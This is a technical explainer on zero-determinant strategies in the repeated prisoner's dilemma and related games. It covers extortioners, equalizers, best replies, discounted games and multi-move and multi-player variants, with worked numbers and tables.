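An equalizer does not control its own payoff. If X plays (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3), Y averages 3 whatever it does. Y can therefore defect in every round without lowering its own payoff, which leaves X with 0.5. Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both know about these strategies might agree to set each other's payoff to R. Neither could then gain by defecting, and each could punish a partner who broke the agreement.

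On a graph with X's average payoff on the horizontal axis and Y's on the vertical axis, X can force a line if and only if the two payoff points at which X cooperated, (3, 3) and (0, 5), lie on one side of it and the two at which X defected, (5, 0) and (1, 1), lie on the other. Points may also lie on the line itself. Akin calls these the sign constraints. They are necessary because X's chance of cooperating can only fall or stay the same after X cooperates, and can only rise or stay the same after X defects. They are sufficient because a small enough φ keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

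The steepest rising line that passes the test is the diagonal through (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the steepest falling one runs from (0, 5) to (5, 0). Along any line that X can force, X's average payoff therefore varies at least as much as Y's. X can fix Y's payoff while its own varies, but not the reverse.

If X cooperates with the same probability in every round, whatever Y does, the two average payoffs also fall on a line. This line slopes downward, so Y can raise its own average only by lowering X's. Ichinose and Masuda (2018) prove in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* that zero-determinant strategies and these unconditional ones are the only memory-one strategies that force the averages onto a line.

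### Why X cannot fix its own payoff

No strategy gives X the same average payoff whatever Y does, however many past rounds X remembers. If Y always defects, X gets 0 or 1 in every round and averages at most 1. If Y always cooperates, X gets 3 or 5 in every round and averages at least 3.

The same obstacle appears in X's probabilities of cooperating. A round of CC gives X 3 and a round of DC gives X 5, both above the target of 2. To hold its average at 2, X would have to change its chance of cooperating in the same direction after both. But that chance can only fall after CC, when X has just cooperated, and can only rise after DC, when X has just defected. Press and Dyson solve for the probabilities and find that p2 would have to be at least 1 and p3 at most 0. That leaves only (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats X's opening move forever. This strategy does not hold X's average at a chosen value either,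 since a Y who alternates between cooperating and defecting gives X 1.5 if X opened with cooperation and 3 if X opened with defection.

### How far the totals can stray

The line describes averages over an endless game, but Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives a bound that applies after any number of rounds. It comes from the step in which the changes cancel. Their sum lies between −1 and 1, and each change is φ times X's lead, so the expected total lead lies between −1/φ and 1/φ. With φ = 1/26, X's total gain differs from three times Y's total gain by at most 26 points in expectation. The expected difference per round is therefore at most 0.26 points after a hundred rounds and 0.026 after a thousand.

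If X opens with defection, X's expected total lead over the target after n rounds is 26 times X's chance of cooperating in round n + 1, so it is never negative. If X opens with cooperation, that lead is never positive. For example, if X opens with cooperation against Always Cooperate, X stays about 9.5 points short of the target in the long run.

A larger φ gives a tighter bound, which is 13 points at φ = 1/13 and 260 points at φ = 1/260. Ueda regards strategies with a small bound as more powerful and leaves open how to find them in general. Ueda also simulated the equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), which has a bound of 3 points, against a Y who moved at random. Averaged over a million games, the total deviation stayed within the bound.

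The bound also covers games in which the players' average payoffs never settle to a long-run value. In Ueda's example, X plays Tit for Tat, and Y alternates between blocks of cooperation and blocks of defection, each three times as long as the one before. Both players' running averages keep swinging between about 2.5 and 1.5, but their totals never differ by more than 5 points. Akin, as well as Hilbe and colleagues, had already shown that X's lead per round goes to zero in such games. Ueda adds the fixed limit on the difference in totals.

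The limit applies to expected values. Tit for Tat involves no chance, so its 5-point limit holds in every game. An extortioner randomises, so in any one game the total lead can by chance go well beyond 26 points. These chance variations grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the lead per round still shrinks to zero.

### Games that can end

Now suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. It then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and a player's average payoff is their expected total payoff divided by that number.

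Hilbe and colleagues extend the averaging argument to this case. They multiply the probability p of cooperating next round by δ, the chance that there is a next round. Adding up the changes over the whole game gives the expected number of rounds after the first in which X cooperates, minus the expected number of all rounds in which X cooperates. This equals minus X's chance of cooperating in round 1. The first move therefore affects the result, whereas in an endless game its effect on the average vanishes.

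An extortioner must open with defection, because against Always Defect the players can reach only one point on the extortion line, (1, 1), and they reach it only if X never cooperates. X then divides each of the four probabilities from the endless game by δ. At δ = 0.9, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) becomes about (0.94, 0.56, 0.30, 0).

None of the results may exceed 1, and this rules out short games. For χ = 3 the lowest p1 in the endless game is 9/13, at φ = 1/13, so δ must be at least 9/13, an average of 3.25 rounds. At exactly that value, X has one extortionate strategy left, (1, 0, 7/9, 0) with an opening defection. Ichinose and Masuda derive the smallest extortion factor that X can enforce for each δ. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1:

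| δ | Average number of rounds | Smallest possible χ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | none |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.31 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.03 |

Mild extortion requires a longer game than harsh extortion. In an endless game, a mild extortioner almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation. In a short game, X can't provide that much future cooperation, because the game will often end first.

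Extortioners and generous strategies exist only if δ is above a threshold, the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). Equalizers also exist at the threshold itself. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the threshold is 1/2, which is also the lowest δ at which a threat of permanent defection can sustain mutual cooperation. The only equalizer at that δ is (1, 0, 1/2, 0). Whatever Y does, it averages 3 if X opens with cooperation and 1 if X opens with defection. Raising P to 2.8 raises the threshold to about 0.93, which corresponds to an average game of 15 rounds.

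A generous X must open with cooperation, for the mirror image of the extortioner's reason. Against Always Cooperate, the only point on the generous line that the players can reach is (3, 3), so X must never defect. Hilbe and colleagues give a striking example at δ = 4/5. The probabilities (1, 1/8, 3/4, 0) make X an extortioner with χ = 2 after an opening defection and a generous player with χ = 2 after an opening cooperation:

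| | X opens with defection | X opens with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Y always cooperates | X 3.5, Y 2.25 | X 3, Y 3 |
| Y always defects | X 1, Y 1 | X 0.78, Y 1.89 |

X cannot force equal average payoffs if the game can end. X would have to defect from the first move to match a Y who always defects, and cooperate from the first move to match a Y who always cooperates, but X doesn't know which Y it faces when it makes that move. Tit for Tat therefore forces equal averages only in the endless game, though it comes close in a long game that can end. The expected totals over a whole game can still differ by up to 5 points.

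Dimou and McAvoy determine which relations X can enforce when the game can end. For any relation, they give an exact condition and the smallest δ that allows it, and a computer can find both quickly by linear programming. Their condition covers strategies of any complexity, so the minimum δ for a given line applies to every strategy X could use, not only memory-one strategies.

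## Why is always cooperating the best reply to an extortioner?

Against an extortioner, the two players' average payoffs always fall on the extortion line, and Y's play only determines where. Because the line slopes upward, the highest point the players can reach is best for both Y and X. That point is where the line leaves the convex hull at its upper end.

### Where the line leaves the hull

Write x for X's average payoff and y for Y's. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1 and χ = 3, the extortion line is x = 3y − 2. It starts at (1, 1), climbs to the right and leaves the hull through the edge between (3, 3) and (5, 0). Everywhere on that edge, 3x + 2y = 15. Here is the same sum for each outcome of a single round, with its general form alongside:

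| Outcome | Payoffs (X, Y) | 3x + 2y | General form: (R − S)x + (T − R)y |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | 15 | R(T − S) |
| DC | 5, 0 | 15 | R(T − S) |
| CD | 0, 5 | 10 | (S + T − R)(T − S) |
| DD | 1, 1 | 5 | P(T − S) |

The sum 3x + 2y is at most 15 in every round, so its average over rounds is also at most 15. On the extortion line, this average equals 11y − 6, so y is at most 21/11, about 1.91, and x is at most 41/11, about 3.73.

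Always Cooperate reaches this limit. If Y never defects, every round is CC or DC, and both score exactly 15. The average payoffs therefore lie on both the edge and the extortion line, which cross only at (41/11, 21/11), the pair already found from the shares of CC (7/11) and DC (4/11).

For other payoffs, the expressions in the last column replace the numbers. The value for DD is always below R(T − S), because P is less than R. The value for CD does not exceed R(T − S) as long as S + T is at most 2R, and only this step needs that condition. If S + T equals 2R, Y loses nothing in a CD round. Y still can't gain from this, because an extortioner's chance of cooperating after any round is below 1, so each defection risks a DD round.

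Press and Dyson stated the result without a geometric argument. In *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Chen and Zinger (2014) proved it with calculus by showing that raising any of Y's four probabilities of cooperating never lowers either player's payoff. Their proof assumes that Y uses a memory-one strategy. The geometric proof is shorter and holds however Y chooses its moves.

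### What a defection costs Y

The proof shows that Y can't do better than 21/11, but it doesn't explain why defecting doesn't help Y when it always brings more in the current round. The reason is easiest to see with the payoffs R, S, T, P = 1, −1, 2, 0, where a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. The simple χ = 3 extortioner for that game cooperates with probability 5/7 after Y cooperates and never after Y defects. Each time Y cooperates, it loses 1 and gets 2 in the next round with probability 5/7, for an expected gain of 10/7 − 1 = 3/7. Y's average payoff is therefore 3/7 times the share of rounds in which it cooperates, which is highest when Y always cooperates. X receives 2 and gives up 1 with probability 5/7, for an expected gain of 9/7.

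With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the value of a defection depends on what X does in the same round. Suppose X plays the extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) and Y cooperates in every round except one.

- **If X cooperates in that round,** Y gets 5 instead of 3. X's chance of cooperating in the next round falls from 11/13 to 1/2, which is a drop of 9/26. Once Y cooperates again, 15/26 of the drop carries over from each round to the next. Added up over the rest of the game, X cooperates in 9/11 of a round less, and Y loses 3 points for each such round. Y gains 2 and loses 27/11, about 2.45.
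- **If X defects in that round,** Y gets 1 instead of 0. X's chance of cooperating next falls from 7/26 to 0, and X cooperates in 7/11 of a round less overall. Y gains 1 and loses 21/11, about 1.91.

So a CD round costs Y 5/11 of a point in the end and a DD round costs 10/11. The same numbers come straight out of the geometry, because CD falls 5 short of the 15 in the table and DD falls 10 short:

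Y's average = (21 − 5 × share of CD − 10 × share of DD) / 11.

The size of φ makes no difference here, because a smaller φ makes the drop in X's cooperation smaller but longer-lasting in the same proportion.

The formula makes it easy to compare replies to this extortioner. The first two columns of numbers give the long-run shares of the two outcomes in which Y defects:

| Y's reply | CD | DD | Y's average | X's average |
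|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for Tat | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 21% | 39% | 1.45 | 2.36 |
| Toss a fair coin each round | 15% | 35% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Generous Tit for Tat, forgiving a third of defections | 5% | 38% | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Defect only after CC | 20% | 4% | 1.78 | 3.35 |
| Defect at random in a tenth of rounds | 6% | 4% | 1.84 | 3.53 |
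| Always Cooperate | 0% | 0% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift does slightly worse than flipping a coin. A player Y who uses it cooperates after DD to try to restore mutual cooperation, but this X always defects after DD, so the next round is DC and Y then defects again. Play can stay at CC for a while if it begins there, but once X defects, it never returns to CC.

If Y defects only after CC, it defects when X is most likely to cooperate, and about 85% of its defections exploit X. It still ends up 0.13 below Always Cooperate, because each successful defection loses Y 5/11 of a point, however well timed.

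### Complicated replies and games that end

The geometric proof uses only two facts, that average payoffs lie in the hull and that X keeps them on the line. Both hold for any reply, however complicated, so no reply gives Y an average payoff above 21/11.

The ceiling also applies if Y's average never settles. Ueda's bound on how far the totals can stray from the line also limits Y's total payoff. If X opens with defection, Y's expected total after n rounds is at most 21/11 × n, for any n and any reply. If X opens with cooperation, the total can exceed this by at most 78/11, or about 7 points over the whole game.

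The proof also works for a game that continues with probability δ after each round. A player's average payoff is still a weighted average of the four single-round payoffs, with later rounds counting for less, so it lies in the same convex hull. As Ueda notes, these weighted shares of the outcomes always exist, so the proof doesn't have to deal with averages that never converge. X still has to open with defection, and *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) extends this requirement to games with more than two players.

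At δ = 0.9, for example, if Y always cooperates, the averages are again 41/11 for X and 21/11 for Y. X defects and Y cooperates in the first round, so Y scores nothing, but X's higher chances of cooperating afterward make up for it exactly. The expected totals are 37.3 points for X and 19.1 for Y. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, found the same best reply by differentiating Y's discounted payoff with respect to each of its probabilities. They proved that if Y keeps improving its payoff, it ends up always cooperating, whatever strategy it starts with.

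If Y knows which round is last, however, Y should defect in it, because X can't react. After a long run of cooperation by Y, this gains Y 2 points with probability 7/11 and 1 point with probability 4/11, or 1.64 on average. In a game of a thousand rounds, it raises Y's average score per round by less than 0.002.

### The payoffs for any extortion factor

Balancing moves between CC and DC, as for χ = 3, gives the payoffs for any χ when Y always cooperates. X leaves CC with probability 1 − p1 and returns from DC with probability p3, so the shares of CC and DC are in the ratio of p3 to 1 − p1. Both of these contain φ as a factor, so φ cancels. Inserting the extortion formulas for p1 and p3 gives

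share of rounds in which X defects = (χ − 1)(R − P) / [χ(R − S) + (T − R)].

Call this share d. Each DC round in place of CC adds T − R to X's payoff and takes R − S from Y's, so

- X's average = R + d(T − R)
- Y's average = R − d(R − S).

With the standard payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, an extortioner X with extortion factor χ defects against an always-cooperating Y in a fraction d = 2(χ − 1)/(3χ + 2) of rounds, which is 4/11 when χ = 3. The average payoffs per round are then (13χ + 2)/(3χ + 2) for X and (3χ + 12)/(3χ + 2) for Y, as Press and Dyson found.

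Chen and Zinger give the corresponding payoffs for every rising line that X can force, including those with a baseline K above P. The only change in the formula for d is that R − K replaces R − P. On the line X − 2 = 3 × (Y − 2), where K is 2, Always Cooperate gives X 3.36 and Y 2.45. If K equals R, d is zero and both players average R. Chen and Zinger also correct an error in Press and Dyson's printed formula for the four probabilities, where φ is off by a factor of P − S. That factor is 1 with the usual payoffs, and the error doesn't affect the payoffs from Always Cooperate because φ cancels.

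The next table shows what X gains by demanding more, if Y goes on cooperating in every round:

| χ | X's average | Y's average | Total | Rounds in which X defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 | 25% |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 | 36% |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 | 47% |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 | 56% |
| 100 | 4.31 | 1.03 | 5.34 | 66% |
| limit | 4.33 | 1 | 5.33 | 67% |

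As χ rises, the point moves along the edge from (3, 3) toward the corner (13/3, 1), and the players' combined payoff falls. X's gains from raising χ also diminish quickly. At χ = 5, X gets 71% of its maximum possible gain over the mutual-cooperation payoff, and doubling χ to 10 adds only 0.18 per round.

Y's reason to cooperate shrinks along with Y's share. Each DD round lowers Y's eventual total by 10/(3χ + 2) points, and each CD round lowers it by half as much. These losses are 0.91 and 0.45 at χ = 3, and 0.033 and 0.017 at χ = 100. Always Cooperate remains a best reply for every finite χ, but its advantage is small when χ is large. Against an extortioner with χ = 100, a Y who always defects loses only 0.03 points per round and reduces X's payoff by 3.31. As χ goes to infinity, Y's payoff approaches 1 either way, so the reason to cooperate disappears. Press and Dyson point out that this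 limits how much X can sensibly demand. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) cites experiments in which human players often turn down even milder demands out of concern for fairness.

### Other replies that do equally well

Always Cooperate is one of several best replies. When S + T is below 2R, any strategy that makes the long-run shares of CD and DD both zero gives Y the maximum average payoff.

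Chen and Zinger show that, among memory-one strategies, a best reply by Y must cooperate with certainty after CC and DC. When Y cooperates steadily, play against an extortioner keeps moving between these two outcomes, so even a small chance of defecting after either one would make Y defect in a lasting share of rounds. Y's chances of cooperating after CD (q3) and DD (q4) can take any value, because those outcomes stop occurring. The best replies therefore have the form (1, 1, q3, q4). Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift are not best replies, because they at least sometimes defect after DC, when X has exploited them.

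The opening move can matter if q4 is zero. A Y who plays (1, 1, q3, q4) and opens with cooperation never defects, so its play is identical to Always Cooperate. If Y opens with defection, the players may reach DD. An extortioner always defects after DD, and with q4 = 0 Y does too, so both stay there and average 1. For example, a Y who plays (1, 1, 0, 0) always repeats its own opening move. Against our extortioner, it earns 1.91 if it opens with cooperation and 1 if it opens with defection.

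Any q4 above zero eventually gets Y out of DD. If q4 is 0.01, Y stays there for 100 rounds on average and then cooperates forever. Y loses about 91 points in total because of the delay, but this doesn't change its average over an endless game.

Strategies with a longer memory produce more ties of this kind. Suppose Y defects in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and cooperates in all the others. It never stops defecting, but the share of rounds in which it defects falls toward zero. After a million rounds it has defected 20 times and is fewer than 20 points behind Always Cooperate, out of about 1.9 million.

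These ties mostly disappear if the game continues with a probability δ below 1, because every round then has some weight in the average. Defecting in any round Y might reach lowers its expected payoff, so Y's best replies are the strategies under which it never defects. They can still differ from Always Cooperate in what Y would do if it had defected.

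## When is always cooperating not the best reply?

The proof that Y should always cooperate assumes that S + T is no higher than 2R, that the line X enforces between the two players' payoffs slopes upward, and that there are two players with two moves each. If one of these conditions fails, Y may do better by defecting some of the time, although always cooperating is still best in several such games.

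Any line that X can force separates CC and CD from DC and DD. In the kite for payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1, the line therefore crosses the edge between CC and DC, where Y always cooperates, and the edge between CD and DD, where Y always defects. Always Cooperate puts the players at one end of the line, Always Defect puts them at the other, and every other reply puts them between the two. Y should always cooperate if Y's payoff is higher at the Always Cooperate end, and always defect if it is lower there.

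With other payoffs the hull can be a triangle. If S + T is greater than 2R, mutual cooperation lies inside the hull and the line continues past the point for Always Cooperate. If S + T is less than 2P, mutual defection lies inside the hull and the line continues past the point for Always Defect.

### When taking turns beats mutual cooperation

Mirani and McAvoy study a prisoner's dilemma with R, S, T, P = 2, −1, 7, 0. Two players who take turns defecting average 3 each, while mutual cooperation gives them 2. If X plays Tit for Tat, Y earns 2 per round by always cooperating but averages 3 per round by defecting every second round, because X copies each of Y's moves one round later and so the two take turns defecting.

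The same thing happens with an extortioner. For χ = 2 and φ = 1/20, X's strategy in this game is (0.9, 0.25, 0.45, 0):

| Y's reply | CC | CD | DC | DD | Y's average | X's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Always Cooperate | 82% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 1.45 | 2.91 |
| Cooperate except after CC | 27% | 24% | 46% | 3% | 1.77 | 3.53 |

Both players gain when Y defects after mutual cooperation. Y defects and earns 7 points in about a quarter of the rounds, and X compensates by defecting more often.

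The geometric proof breaks at the step that compares the four outcomes. With these payoffs the sum (R − S)x + (T − R)y is 3x + 5y, which equals 16 for CC and DC, 0 for DD and 32 for CD. In the standard game CD scored less than CC, but here it scores twice as much. Since x = 2y on the extortion line,

Y's average = (16 + 16 × share of CD − 16 × share of DD) / 11.

When Y defects, the outcome is CD if X cooperates and DD if X defects. Y therefore earns more than it would by always cooperating if it defects only when X is more likely than not to cooperate. This X is that likely to cooperate only after CC, when it does so with probability 0.9. A best reply for Y is to defect after CC and cooperate after every other outcome.

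The extortion line leaves the hull at (4, 2), so Y's average can't exceed 2. To reach that point, the players would have to produce only CD and DC rounds. They can't quite do this, because X randomises and Y has to move without knowing what X will do. How close they get depends on φ:

| φ | X's strategy | Y's best reply | Y's average | X's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | (0.87, 0, 0.6, 0) | Defect only after CC | 1.75 | 3.49 |
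| 1/20 | (0.9, 0.25, 0.45, 0) | Defect only after CC | 1.77 | 3.53 |
| 1/200 | (0.99, 0.925, 0.045, 0) | Defect whenever X has just cooperated | 1.93 | 3.86 |

When φ is small, X usually repeats its own last move for many rounds, so Y can predict X well and play the opposite. As φ shrinks, the averages approach 4 and 2. Always Cooperate earns 1.45 in all three rows. In the standard game Y can reply well without knowing φ, but here, as Mirani and McAvoy point out, the best reply depends on φ, which Y may have no way of knowing.

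If S + T is only slightly above 2R, Always Cooperate can still be a best reply. In general, a defection helps Y if X's chance of cooperating in that round is above

(R − P) / (S + T − R − P).

This threshold is 1/2 for the payoffs 2, −1, 7, 0 and 0.91 for 3, 0, 6.2, 1. In the second game, an extortioner with χ = 3 and φ = 0.05 plays (0.8, 0.17, 0.41, 0). Its highest cooperation probability, 0.8, is below the threshold, so Y should always cooperate. With φ = 0.01 the strategy is (0.96, 0.834, 0.082, 0), and Y does better by defecting after CC, but only by about 0.01 per round.

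Always cooperating can also fail to be the best reply to a strategy that forces equal payoffs. With R = 2, S = −1, T = 7 and P = 0, Mirani and McAvoy let X play (1, 0.12, 0.88, 0), which gives both players the same average payoff. If Y always cooperates, both get 2. If Y alternates between cooperating and defecting regardless of X's moves, both get 2.79. Hill-climbing learners in Mirani and McAvoy's simulations sometimes settle at 2 and never find the better reply.

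### When taking turns is worse than mutual defection

With the payoffs 1, −3, 2, 0, which Chen and Fu use, S + T is −1 and 2P is 0. An extortioner with χ = 2 and φ = 1/10 plays (0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0). Against Always Cooperate the game is at CC in 8/9 of the rounds and at DC in the rest, so Y averages 5/9 and X averages 10/9. No reply earns Y more. The relevant sum is now 4x + y, which equals 5 for CC and DC, 0 for DD and −10 for CD, so

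Y's average = (5 − 15 × share of CD − 5 × share of DD) / 9.

Y's best reply is unchanged, but some replies are now worse than Always Defect. If Y plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, it cooperates after DD while X defects, so Y loses 3 points. Y then defects, and X, who cooperates with probability 0.8 after DC, usually loses 3 points. In the long run, 36% of rounds are CD, 32% are DC and 32% are DD. Y averages −0.23, which is more than the extortioner's −0.45.

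The relation X − 0 = 2 × (Y − 0) still holds, but when both payoffs are below P, X loses twice as much as Y instead of gaining twice as much. This never happens in the standard game, because no point on the extortion line within the hull lies below (1, 1). Chen and Fu matched extortioners with randomly drawn memory-one opponents. The extortioner never finished behind its opponent with payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1, but sometimes did with 1, −3, 2, 0. Chen and Fu conclude that an extortioner is unbeatable only if S + T is at least 2P.

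Y lowers its own payoff by beating the extortioner, though, since it could have averaged 0 by always defecting or 0.56 by always cooperating. A Y that cares only about its own payoff would never choose to win this way, but one that wants to punish X or finish ahead might. On this line, Y can win by at most 1/3 of a point per round, at (−2/3, −1/3), where the line leaves the hull at its lower end.

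The condition on 2P also matters to a Y who is trying out a little cooperation. Suppose Y has been defecting against an extortioner, cooperates once and goes back to defecting. It loses P − S in that round. X then cooperates with probability p3 in the next round and, as long as it keeps cooperating, continues with probability p2 each time, which makes p3/(1 − p2) rounds of cooperation on average. Each of them is worth T − P to Y. Inserting the extortion formulas gives

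Y's net gain = [(T − P)² − (P − S)²] / [χ(T − P) + (P − S)],

and this is positive exactly when S + T is above 2P. With the standard payoffs and χ = 3, one act of cooperation gains Y 1.15 points. With 1, −3, 2, 0 and χ = 2, it loses Y 0.71 points. In that game cooperating now and then is worse than never cooperating, even though always cooperating is best of all.

This explains why Chen and Zinger's calculus proof needs both payoff conditions while the geometric proof needs only one. Chen and Zinger showed that cooperating more never lowers Y's payoff, whatever strategy Y starts from, which is a stronger result than Always Cooperate being a best reply. Mirani and McAvoy found that learners can get stuck at mutual defection in a game with S + T below 2P.

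### Flat and falling lines

Always Cooperate is a best reply to an equalizer, but so is every other strategy, because Y's choice affects only X's payoff. The equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), for example, holds Y's payoff at 2, while X gets 3.67 if Y always cooperates and 0.75 if Y always defects. An equalizer fixes Y's payoff at a weighted mean of P and R, with weights 1 − p1 and p4. In this example both weights are 1/3, so the payoff is halfway between 1 and 3.

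Mirani and McAvoy prove that, if we exclude the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats X's own last move, only equalizers make Y indifferent in this way. If a reply whose four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1 is a best reply to X, then X is an equalizer. Against any other strategy, Y can improve on such a reply by changing at least one probability.

Dimou and McAvoy show that in other games too, X can't fix Y's payoff below the highest average that Y could guarantee for itself in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that average is P.

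If X forces a line that slopes downward, Y gains by cooperating less. One such X plays (2/3, 1, 0, 1) and forces the two average payoffs to add up to 5. If Y always cooperates, X eventually defects and then never cooperates again, since p3 is 0. Y gets 0, the lowest possible average, and X gets 5. If Y always defects, X soon cooperates in every round, so Y gets 5 and X gets 0.

A less extreme example is the strategy (5/8, 1/2, 1/8, 3/8), which forces X's average plus twice Y's average to equal 6. Y earns 0.75 by always cooperating, which gives X 4.5, but 2.71 by always defecting, which gives X 0.57. This line has the form used for extortion, with baseline K = 2 and χ = −2. According to Mirani and McAvoy, χ on such lines must be no higher than both −(T − K)/(K − S) and −(K − S)/(T − K). With K = 2 these are −1.5 and −0.67, so χ has to be −1.5 or lower.

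### Other games with two players and two moves

The geometric proof uses T > S, R > P and S + T ≤ 2R, but not T > R or P > S, the two inequalities that make defecting better in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The result therefore also holds in several other games, provided that X can force an extortionate line in them.

An extortionate strategy is possible only if X's lead after DC is not negative, because X has just defected and its chance of cooperating cannot fall. T − P must therefore be at least χ(S − P). In a prisoner's dilemma S is below P, so this holds for every χ. If S is above P, χ can be at most (T − P)/(S − P).

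| Game | R, S, T, P | Possible χ above 1 | Is Always Cooperate a best reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | any | yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma, S + T above 2R | 2, −1, 7, 0 | any | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma, S + T below 2P | 1, −3, 2, 0 | any | yes, but Y can beat X |
| Donation game | 1, −1, 2, 0 | any | yes |
| Hawk-dove | 1, 0, 2, −1 | up to 3 | yes |
| Chicken | 6, 2, 7, 0 | up to 3.5 | yes |
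| Stag hunt | 10, 0, 8, 8 | any | yes, but X loses by extorting |

In a donation game, a player who cooperates bears a cost c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. Then S + T equals R + P, which always lies between 2P and 2R, so everything said about the standard game holds. Dimou and McAvoy also consider players with different costs and benefits. In their example, X gives up 1 to give Y 3, and Y gives up 1 to give X 2, so mutual cooperation gives Y 2 and X 1. X can still force equal averages by cooperating with probability 3/4 after Y cooperates and never after Y defects. Both players then average 1.25 if Y always cooperates, which is Y's best reply. To get twice as much as Y, X lowers the probability to 4/7. Always cooperating is still Y's best reply, and the averages become 10/7 for X and 5/7 for Y.

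**Hawk-dove and chicken.** In hawk-dove, two players compete for a resource. Two doves share it, a hawk takes it from a dove, and two hawks fight, which costs them more in total than the resource is worth. Playing dove is cooperating. The snowdrift game and chicken have the same structure: mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. Guo (2014), in *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games*, writes the payoffs as 1, 1 − r, 1 + r, 0 and finds that for r between 0 and 1 the extortion factor can be at most (1 + r)/(1 − r).

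With the hawk-dove payoffs in the table, r is 1/2 and the limit on χ is 3. An extortioner with χ = 2 can play (3/5, 0, 1/5, 0), and if Y always plays dove, X averages 5/3 and Y averages 1/3. At χ = 3, X's probabilities after both DC and DD are zero, so once X plays hawk, it plays hawk forever. The harshest extortion in this game is to play hawk in every round. Y then gets −1 in each round it plays hawk and 0 in each round it plays dove, so its best reply is always to play dove.

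Y has a stronger counter-threat in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) shows that a player can extort the extortioner if the payoff each player can guarantee is higher than the lowest payoff from matching moves. In chicken with R = 6, S = 2, T = 7 and P = 0, a player can guarantee 2 by cooperating, while mutual defection pays 0. If Y always defects, an extortioner averages 0 and could get 2 by cooperating instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner facing Always Defect already gets P and cannot do better by changing strategy.

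In a stag hunt, R is higher than T, so a player who expects the other to cooperate wants to cooperate too. X can force an extortionate line with any χ, and Always Cooperate is Y's best reply. With R = 10, S = 0, T = 8, P = 8 and χ = 3, X averages 9.71 and Y averages 8.57. But if X always cooperated, Y would have no reason to defect and X would average 10. X earns 2 points less in each DC round than it would from mutual cooperation, so extortion puts X ahead of Y but lowers X's own payoff.

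**Changing payoffs.** In *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma*, Nakamura and Ueda (2026) study a game that alternates between two payoff tables each round. The average of the two tables is a prisoner's dilemma, but for some pairs of tables X has no zero-determinant strategy that forces the players' average payoffs to be equal. Tit for Tat can also fail to equalize them. If Y repeatedly defects twice and then cooperates twice, the outcomes against Tit for Tat cycle through CD, DD, DC and CC. CD and DC always occur under one table and DD and CC under the other, so the differences between the players' payoffs need not cancel out.

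### More than two moves

Dimou and McAvoy also study a donation game with two levels of cooperation. A small donation costs 1 and gives the other player 3, while a large donation costs 2.5 and gives 4. Each player gets 2 if both make small donations, 1.5 if both make large donations, and 0 if both defect.

X can force an extortionate line in this game for every χ above 1. It can do so with a rule that depends only on Y's last move, but several such rules force the same line. Both of the following give X twice Y's average:

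| Y's last move | X's reply under rule A | X's reply under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | defect | defect |
| Small donation | large with probability 10/21, otherwise defect | small with probability 5/7, otherwise defect |
| Large donation | large with probability 6/7, otherwise defect | large with probability 4/7, otherwise small |

Under rule A, Y averages 0.90 if it always makes small donations and 0.93 if it always makes large ones. Under rule B, it averages 1.14 with small donations and 1.07 with large ones. Because X looks only at Y's last move, mixing the moves gives Y an average in between. Y's best reply is therefore to cooperate fully against rule A, but to make only small donations against rule B. X also does better with rule B, averaging 2.29 instead of 1.86.

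With two moves and the standard payoffs, Y can find its best reply from the line alone. Here Y also has to know how X forces the line, just as it has to know φ in the prisoner's dilemma with S + T above 2R. Never cooperating is still the worst of the three constant replies, since it leaves Y with 0.

### More than two players

In a public goods game, each player contributes either one point or nothing to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. If r is above 1 but below the number of players N, the group does best when everyone contributes, but in a single round each player earns more by contributing nothing.

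Take three players and r = 2. Suppose X contributes with probability 1/5 for each of the other two who contributed in the previous round. X then averages twice as much as the other two do on average:

| What the other two do | X's average | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always contribute | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only the second contributes | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
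| Neither contributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

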